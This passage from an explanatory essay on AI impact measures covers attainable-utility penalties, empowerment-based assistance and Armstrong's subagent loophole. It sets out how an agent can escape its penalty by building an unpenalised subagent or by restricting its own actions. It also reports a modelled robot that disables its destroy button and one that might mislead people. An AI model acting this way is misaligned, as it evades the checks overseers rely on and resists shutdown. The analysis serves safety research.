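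### The objections in the comments

Krakovna thought that the new penalty set the task and the penalty directly against each other, so that, depending on $\lambda$, the agent would either do nothing or maximise its reward. Krakovna also held that the penalty couldn't prevent side effects even in principle. Random goals have a decent chance of covering what people care about, but the task reward usually doesn't capture it well, which is why impact measures are needed in the first place. The virus-designing AI would be penalised for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic. Krakovna proposed a better test, in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. At some value of $\lambda$, a good penalty should make the agent put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world, rather than switching straight from doing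 nothing to taking over.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2021 power paper, doubted that the idea made sense. He argued that pursuing a goal over time means doing things now that make later success more likely, so it's unclear how an agent could pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager who has to make many paperclips this month without upgrading the machines. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, lengthen the working day or switch to steel that causes fewer defects. Turner called these good questions but still felt the idea had some merit.

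Turner was initially 65% confident that, for superhuman agents, it was better to penalise gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal than gains in its ability to achieve other goals. Within about a year, Turner had come to think that penalising the average gain across goals gave more sensible incentives. The posts now open with a warning based on Turner's later view that a trained agent doesn't aim for reward. The own-goal penalty measures only the agent's power to collect its reward $R$, and on this later view an agent trained on $R$ wouldn't necessarily seek power for that purpose.

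### Loosening the penalty gradually

Whatever the penalty measures, someone has to choose $\lambda$. Turner proved that it is safe to start $\lambda$ high and lower it gradually if catastrophic plans have a much larger penalty than reasonable ones, perhaps ten times larger.

Suppose a reasonable plan is worth 0.3 to the agent and has an impact of 1, while a takeover is worth 1 and has an impact of 10. The agent picks the plan with the highest value minus $\lambda$ times impact.

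| $\lambda$ | Agent's choice |
|---|---|
| above 0.3 | do nothing |
| between about 0.08 and 0.3 | the reasonable plan |
| below about 0.08 | the takeover |

The top of the safe range is nearly four times the bottom, so designers who halve $\lambda$ each time can't skip over it. This answers Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about overshooting, provided that the impact measure separates the plans by a factor of ten, which the own-goal penalty may not do. Turner notes that this penalty generally stays below $\lambda$ at each step, so a takeover can get ten times the penalty of the reasonable plan only if it takes many more steps, or if the steps of the reasonable plan hardly improve the agent's prospects at the task.

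### A door that opens for the robot

All these penalties measure only what the agent can do. The power paper's remark that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately has the same limitation, because the options the robot protects are its own.

Suppose a robot and a person share a flat with a hall, a kitchen and a study. Both are in the hall, and each can walk to either room in one step and stay there. Shut doors open automatically for the robot but not for the person. The robot gets a one-time reward of 0.1 for shutting both doors, which saves heat. The table uses a discount rate of 0.9 and calculates POWER with independent, uniformly distributed rewards for being in each of the three places.

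| | Doors open | Doors shut |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's attainable utility, if the goal is to be in the kitchen | 9 | 9 |
| Person's attainable utility, same goal | 9 | 0 |
| Robot's POWER | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Person's POWER | 3/4 | 1/2 |

If the auxiliary goals concern only where the robot is, shutting the doors doesn't change its attainable utility for any of them, so the AUP penalty is zero for every $\lambda$. The own-goal penalty is also zero, because shutting the doors uses up a reward and creates no new one. Adding goals that also mention the doors would help only a little, because if the robot can reopen the doors in one step, its attainable utility for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 shifts by at most one point.

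Turner's defence of AUP in SafeLife explains when this gap doesn't matter. Nobody else acts on a SafeLife board, so people could act there only through the agent, and protecting its options protects theirs. Turner thought it was a great question where this stops being true. It isn't true in the flat, because the person walks around without the robot's help.

Shah described the general difficulty as a gap in the argument. What matters is whether people can still pursue their goals, but the penalty restrains the agent's pursuit of its own. The obvious way to connect the two is to assume that an agent with little power leaves everyone else about as able to pursue their goals as before. But the robot in the flat shut two doors without gaining any power. Turner could fairly reply that two shut doors aren't a catastrophe and that the person can still switch the robot off, though that would only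 stop it shutting more doors, not reopen these two.

### Helping by giving people more options

The obvious fix is to count other people's options directly. *Be Considerate* (2021) does this in a form close to AUP. In one of its settings, the agent finishes its task before others act, and its reward includes an estimate of how well they can do from the state it leaves behind. The agent needs only a probability distribution over value functions, so it doesn't have to know who the others are or what they want. A coefficient sets how much they count, from not at all to more than the agent's own task. In the flat, even a weight of a few hundredths on the person's lost 9 points would outweigh the 0.1 for shutting the doors.

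Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used empowerment, the information-theoretic measure of control that *Concrete Problems* had considered penalising in the agent. They rewarded the agent for increasing it in the person:

$$R(s_a,s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h).$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the agent and the person, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight on the person's empowerment. The empowerment term is meant to let the agent help the person reach a goal without guessing what the goal is.

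They tested this first in a gridworld where heavy blocks trap a simulated person in the centre. The helper can move the blocks but can't see the goal. A rival helper that inferred the goal from the person's movements did best when it had two candidates and one was right, succeeding every time in an average of 2.6 steps. When every square was a candidate, its success rate fell to 50% because it sometimes put a block on the true goal. The person then stood beside the block and could give no further sign of wanting to go there. The empowerment helper succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps.

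Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. Each played 50 rounds with a copilot trained to raise empowerment and 50 with one trained without it. On average, players landed 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. The empowerment copilot steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute in such a game, so the researchers approximated it by how widely the lander's outcomes varied across ten random continuations. The study is therefore evidence for this proxy more than for empowerment itself.

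When the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing gives up nearly every later option, so a helper rewarded only for preserving a person's options has a reason to stop them from using any. Du and colleagues found the best weight by trial and error, as Turner's group had done for $\lambda$.

In a comment on *AvE Assistance via Empowerment*, a forum post about the paper, Turner wrote that AUP is "secretly trying to preserve human power". Turner liked the paper's idea but preferred a person's average ability to achieve goals to empowerment, and doubted that the method would scale if the agent had to identify a human in its environment. A penalty on the agent's own ability avoids that problem. In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues cite work on two-player games in which an agent that minimised a person's empowerment became hostile and one that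 maximised it became helpful.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. Text that a model can easily predict involves little choice by the writer, so the method trains the assistant to complete the longest stretch whose overall likelihood stays above a threshold, and then stop. The programmer skips the boilerplate and makes the design decisions. The method doesn't need to guess the programmer's goal, but predictable code can still contain a decision that deserves attention, such as a habitual but insecure default.

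*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a large set of real conversations with AI assistants. Severe potential for disempowerment was rare as a percentage but, given how many people use these assistants, still amounted to thousands of conversations a day. Training for short-term user satisfaction may be one cause. An assistant can disempower users without gaining any power itself, so a penalty on its own gains would miss this effect.

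### What happens to the bystander

Helping one person can reduce another's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with boxes and walls. They trained the assistant either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with the random assistant.

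| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise empowerment | Trained to infer the goal |
|---|---|---|
| push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that obscured the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The empowerment assistant expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to interfere. More capability didn't always make things worse, as the third row shows.

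They argue that relative reachability and AUP would miss some of these losses, because a place such as the kitchen in the flat may remain reachable in principle even if the bystander can get there only when the assistant allows it. Their own measure depends on its baseline, an assistant that moves boxes at random. In some layouts the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left the box where it was. The measure counts this as disempowerment because moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. Leaving the box there would not count as disempowerment if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

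Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. Nobody knows how much weight each person's empowerment should get.

### Human power measured in bits

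*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) goes further by making human power the AI's whole objective, and gives algorithms for computing it from a model of the world. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives most of the formulas from explicit requirements. Heitzig and Potham object that AUP and relative reachability take the agent's perspective instead of measuring what people can do.

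Their measure starts with $C_h^g(s)$, the discounted probability that person $h$ attains goal $g$ from state $s$. It relies on a model of how people behave, mistakes included. A person's power is then

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. In the flat, with being in each of the three places as the possible goals and a discount rate of 0.9, the person has $\log_2(1 + 0.81 + 0.81) \approx 1.39$ bits while the doors are open. If the robot shuts the doors and keeps them shut, the person has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

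The power of a whole population is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where a larger $\xi$ protects the least powerful more strongly. Suppose $\xi = 1$ and two people have one bit each. If the AI takes the only bit from one of them, no increase in the other's power can make up for it, however large. This is a direct answer to the bystander problem, and Heitzig and Potham admit that it may seem extreme. The AI also takes account of future power and of uncertainty, and favours better actions without always choosing the best one, because the measure is bound to miss something.

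In small models, this objective leads to appealing behaviour. Suppose a person chooses between two orders and presses the wrong button one time in ten, and the discount rate is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability to get the intended result is about 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because the delays and new mistakes add up, so the robot asks once. It also limits the number of options it offers, since people who sometimes choose badly do worse with a very long menu.

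The robot's response to being switched off is less reassuring. For most settings of the model, it lets people pause it, unless they depend on it too much or would pause it too often. But it usually disables the button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help for good. Self-preservation is on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, and here the robot preserves itself in order to preserve human power. An AUP agent with inaction rollouts can accept shutdown, however useful it expects to be, because it is penalised for escaping.

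Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot might gain more power for itself than for people along the way, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs would help them cooperate. These predictions come from toy models, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail. A bad model of human behaviour could lead the AI to wrongly conclude that it is empowering people. On a large scale, they add, someone would have to settle who counts as human, a question Turner had hoped to avoid by looking only at the agent.

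## How a subagent can get around the penalty

The robot in the flat took options from a person without changing its own. In early 2020, Stuart Armstrong described a more deliberate way to exploit the same gap in the penalty. An agent under an attainable utility penalty can build a second robot, a *subagent*, that becomes powerful and does the task while the agent's own abilities stay the same. A reader had raised a similar worry in the comments on Turner's 2018 post. Armstrong worked out the problem in a series of forum posts, then combined them in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

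### A robot that must not learn to teleport

The first example, in a post now titled *Appendix*, is a gridworld with a very long corridor. A robot gets the task reward when it stands on a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares. If the robot steps on one, it can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

There is also a red button that no robot can reach on foot. The only auxiliary goal is to be on it, so the robot's attainable utility depends on how soon it could learn to teleport. At the start it is two moves from a glowing square and could teleport to the red button on the third turn. With a reward of 1 and a discount rate of 0.9, its attainable utility is 0.73. A step towards the glowing square raises this to 0.81, and a step away lowers it to 0.66. If the penalty has enough weight, the robot zigzags down the corridor,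 always two moves from the nearest glowing square, and reaches the blue button without learning to teleport.

Now suppose that the parts for a second robot are lying nearby. The robot can do the following:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then carry out whatever plan the builder prefers, and it makes the program hard to change.
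3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on.
4. It does nothing from then on.
5. The subagent walks to a glowing square and teleports to the blue button.

During the first three steps, the builder is two moves from a glowing square whether it builds or waits, and its quickest route to the red button is to go there itself. The subagent can't help or hinder during its two idle turns, so the penalty is zero. From the fourth step on, the builder does nothing, which has no penalty. The builder is therefore never penalized, although its subagent can now go anywhere. The plan is worthwhile if walking to the blue button would take more than about three turns longer than building the subagent.

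The example generously assumes that the builder has the parts and skill to make the subagent and can foresee how it will behave. Turner pointed out that Armstrong had implicitly enlarged the set of actions, since the robot can write programs that respond to its own later behaviour. The example also gives the task reward whichever robot presses the button, but this matters less than it seems, because the subagent could carry the builder to the button.

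Armstrong's general argument needs no particular map. Suppose that building the subagent takes one action and that the subagent can see what the builder is doing. The builder gives it this rule for the next turn: if the builder has started to pursue an auxiliary goal, take yourself apart, and otherwise get on with the task. In the future that the Q-value for an auxiliary goal $R$ describes, the builder is pursuing $R$, so the subagent disappears and leaves the builder where it would have been if it had waited:

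$$Q_R(s, \text{build}) = Q_R(s, \varnothing).$$

The penalty is zero because it depends only on futures in which the builder pursues auxiliary goals. The builder never pursues one, so the subagent survives. Adding more auxiliary goals doesn't help much, since the subagent only has to respond to whichever one the builder pursues. The subagent doesn't have to take itself apart if it can instead help or hinder the builder by exactly the right amount. The one restriction on its real plan is that it can't score higher on an auxiliary goal than the builder could have scored alone.

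### Power gained and power lost

Under the stepwise baseline, the builder escapes the penalty by doing nothing. This doesn't work under the inaction baseline, because the builder's earlier actions still count. Armstrong's second gridworld tests this case with a penalty on gains only.

The robot starts eight moves from a red button that it can now reach on foot. The auxiliary goal is again to press that button, and the goal's attainable utility is $0.9^8$, or 0.43. The blue button is nine moves away by a short corridor that passes close to the red button, and 28 moves away by a winding route that stays at least eight moves from it. A heavily penalised robot takes the winding route, which makes the task worth 0.05. If the robot instead takes three turns to build a subagent and sends it down the short corridor, the task is worth 0.28.

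A subagent standing next to the red button could press it in one move, but the penalty depends on the builder's attainable utility, and the builder is still eight moves away. This gets around the penalty only if the builder has given up control of the subagent. If the subagent obeyed a shouted order to press the button, the builder's attainable utility would rise to 0.9, and the penalty would rise too. A subagent that the builder fully controls is in effect part of the builder's body, which AUP already covers.

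The penalty still restricts the subagent. If the short corridor ran over the red button, the builder could collect the auxiliary reward by waiting for the subagent to get there, so the builder's attainable utility would rise towards 1. The subagent would have to take the longer route. Armstrong describes the change as weakening a rule against being able to press the button into a rule against pressing it. If the auxiliary reward came only after an odd number of turns on the button, the subagent could stop there for two turns and walk on, while the builder would incur a penalty just for approaching.

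An agent's ability to reach goals differs from how much of the world is being steered towards its goal. The two rise and fall together as long as the agent can affect the world only through its own actions, as is practically the case in SafeLife. Once it can start something that keeps working without it, more of the world can be steered towards its goal while its own ability stays the same.

Penalties on losses of ability are much harder to get around. If the builder has to give the subagent its own legs, a builder that was 15 moves from the red button can no longer reach it, and its attainable utility drops from 0.21 to zero. It can avoid the penalty only if the subagent stays close enough to the button and obeys orders to press it, so that together they can still do what the builder could do alone.

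A short argument explains the difference. Let $P_A$ be the most that the builder alone could add to an auxiliary value above the baseline, given the program it has written for the subagent, and let $P_{A,S}$ be the most the two could add if both tried. Two robots that both try can do anything that one could do with the other following its program, so

$$P_{A,S} \ge P_A.$$

A penalty that keeps $P_A$ from falling too low also keeps $P_{A,S}$ from falling too low, but one that keeps $P_A$ from rising too high doesn't limit how high $P_{A,S}$ can rise. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* summarises which penalties a subagent defeats.

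| Penalty | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Long list of variables | defeated | holds |
| Relative reachability (losses only) | defeated | holds |
| Attainable utility, gains only | defeated | mostly defeated |
| Attainable utility, any change | defeated | holds for losses, mostly defeated for gains |

One commenter observed that relative reachability and AUP formally have the same subagent problem, but that in practice it hurts only AUP, which is meant to keep the agent's power low. AUP counts gains in power to catch an agent that escapes shutdown, but it can miss gains made through a subagent. If the auxiliary goals reward only what the first robot does, a robot due for shutdown could let people switch it off and leave behind a subagent with no off-switch.

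The table makes relative reachability look better than it is. Naiff and Goel, whose 2023 review restates Armstrong's results, add that gaining power by itself undermines reachability penalties, because a very powerful agent has so many actions available that it can change the world drastically and still be able to reach most states. They also note that an agent could persuade a person to do its bidding instead of building a subagent.

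### Longer comparisons and the agent's own goal

Krakovna had pointed out to Armstrong that the baseline was part of the problem. A reader of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argued that the problem was a familiar case of delayed effects, which any stepwise baseline misses without inaction rollouts. With rollouts, the penalty for switching on the subagent compares a future with the subagent to one without it, while the builder does nothing in both. The reader suggested adding an auxiliary goal that rewards every state except the one just before the subagent existed. In a world where nothing else changes, an inactive builder without a subagent would stay in that state, but a subagent would soon change it, so creating one would incur a penalty.

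Armstrong replied that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that begins when the subagent is built. In the corridor with the glowing squares, the subagent then can't put anyone on the red button, but it can still learn to teleport. The builder also incurs the penalty only once, and a clever subagent can keep it small, so building one may have a lower penalty than doing anything else useful. The reader agreed that building the subagent could have the lower penalty, and attributed this to the winding road problem, in which a stepwise penalty with rollouts applies again at every turn of the wheel. Rollouts increase the penalty for building a subagent, sometimes enough to deter the agent, but they don't remove the incentive to build one.

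Another reader, Flo, who summarised the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that building a subagent would incur no penalty. If subagents are possible, building one might be the best way to pursue almost any auxiliary goal. Using up parts and time on one general-purpose subagent could then reduce the builder's attainable utility for every auxiliary goal. Armstrong had partly allowed for this, noting that a subagent may have to compensate the builder for the resources used to build it. Whether it could do so in time depends on the environment, and nobody has tested this.

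Turner hoped that the own-goal penalty would remove the builder's incentive to make a subagent, because a subagent that kept the builder's ability to pursue its task reward $R$ constant would also keep the builder from doing better at $R$.

Armstrong found a way around this too, using an idea from a reader called Ofer. Suppose the builder needs $N$ turns to finish the subagent. It programs the subagent to hold the builder back for one turn and then pursue $R$ if it is ready on time, or to pursue $R$ at once if it is ready a turn late. The reward arrives at the same moment in both cases, so continuing to build makes the builder no better able to pursue $R$ than pausing would, and the penalty is zero. Once the subagent is running, the builder does nothing and incurs no further penalty. Armstrong assumes that building is close to the best plan for $R$. Building can't be the best plan, because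 Turner's formula makes the agent wait whenever waiting is as good as any alternative.

Turner thought this loophole probably came from one more design choice that could be fixed, as several earlier objections to AUP had. In a comment on Armstrong's first post, Turner had written that the main open challenge in measuring impact was the general problem that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power. Turner also conceded that a loophole that had survived every other improvement was likely to be harder to fix, but didn't consider this strong evidence. Armstrong hoped AUP could work for superintelligent agents but expected it wouldn't.

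### Measures that do not refer to the agent

Armstrong calls relative reachability and AUP *indexical* because they are defined by what one particular agent could do. The alternative is to penalise changes in the world itself, whoever makes them. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables, which Armstrong calls "twenty billion questions", works like this. With the inaction baseline, building a subagent doesn't help the builder avoid this penalty. If the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange differ from what they would have been had the builder done nothing, the penalty is the same whether the builder, the subagent or something else caused the change.

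This repair depends on the inaction baseline, which gives the agent an incentive to undo completed work. It also requires somebody to choose the variables, which AUP's random goals had seemed to make unnecessary. Armstrong suspected that an AUP agent with a rich enough set of auxiliary goals would behave much like one with the long list of variables, and would probably do nothing. Turner disagreed, and gave the set of all linear functions of a camera's pixels as a counterexample. A list also limits only what the agent changes, not what it could change, so an agent could keep gaining power as long as the variables stayed close to their expected values.

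One could instead keep measuring abilities and add the subagent's to the builder's, but the designers would then need a definition of a subagent that a program could apply. Armstrong's test case is a boulder that the robot has set rolling down the short corridor. Nobody would calculate what the boulder could achieve by turning south. But a subagent with a fixed program can't turn south either, and the only difference is that its program, rather than momentum, prevents it. Armstrong thought the general problem of identifying subagents was probably unsolvable.

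If the penalty counted everyone's abilities, it wouldn't need a definition of a subagent, but it would apply to people too. One commenter considered a version of AUP without the comparison with doing nothing, and concluded that it would give the agent a reason to keep people from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal. The commenter thought the loophole existed because the penalty doesn't distinguish people from subagents, and compared the problem to deciding whether parents are responsible when their child breaks a vase. That depends partly on the child's age, and people use elaborate rules to decide. Turner replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already worked in complex environments. The main evidence that they work is SafeLife, which wasn't designed to test whether an agent would build a helper.

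Even a perfect definition of a subagent would not close the loophole, because the agent can get a similar result without building one. In the second gridworld, suppose the robot can disable its own ability to turn while walking. It can then go straight down the short corridor, past the red button, without raising its attainable utility, because it can no longer turn towards the button. Armstrong compared this to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast. An agent that can restrict its own future actions can change what the penalty measures. Turner basically agreed that this was the underlying issue, and wondered whether some design would give the agent no reason to restrict itself.

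### Subagents in later formal work

Research on corrigibility had run into the same problem, since an agent that accepts correction is of little use if the subagents it builds don't. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) models a car factory whose agent can build a second assembly line, run by a subagent that makes only petrol cars. The subagent can either obey a stop signal or ignore it and keep building cars, and both kinds cost the same to build. One version of the agent is indifferent between the two. A version with a further correction to its reward avoids building the unstoppable kind, but also gains a weak incentive to lobby people about the stop button.

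*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) predicts that penalties preserving an agent's flexibility will lead it to build only subagents it can easily stop or redirect. This fits Armstrong's result that the builder does better with an obedient subagent under a penalty on losses, though under a penalty on gains it does better with one it can't control. The 2020 paper calls the mathematical problem of proving safety properties for subagents "still largely open".

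Two 2025 papers make progress by treating the creation of a subagent as an identifiable action. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent an explicit "spawn" action, records every active subagent in the state of the world, and requires each one to inherit the agent's ranked values word for word. Its version of the AUP penalty scores states directly, so it can count changes that a subagent makes to the world. This makes the penalty closer to the long list of variables than to the original AUP.

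The paper also proves that no general procedure can check, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. For any computer program, one can construct an agent that does nothing until the program halts and then misbehaves. Such a procedure could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Checking an agent for a limited number of steps is feasible, but a subagent could wait longer before misbehaving. The guarantee for subagents therefore depends on the values being built in when the agent spawns them.

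*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) penalises actions that create agents that won't accept correction, or agents that create others that won't. It assumes the set of such actions is known and leaves a full definition to others, but suggests that for now the set could consist of actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists correction. Armstrong's robot would avoid the penalty under that definition, because it builds its subagent by assembling parts and trains nothing.
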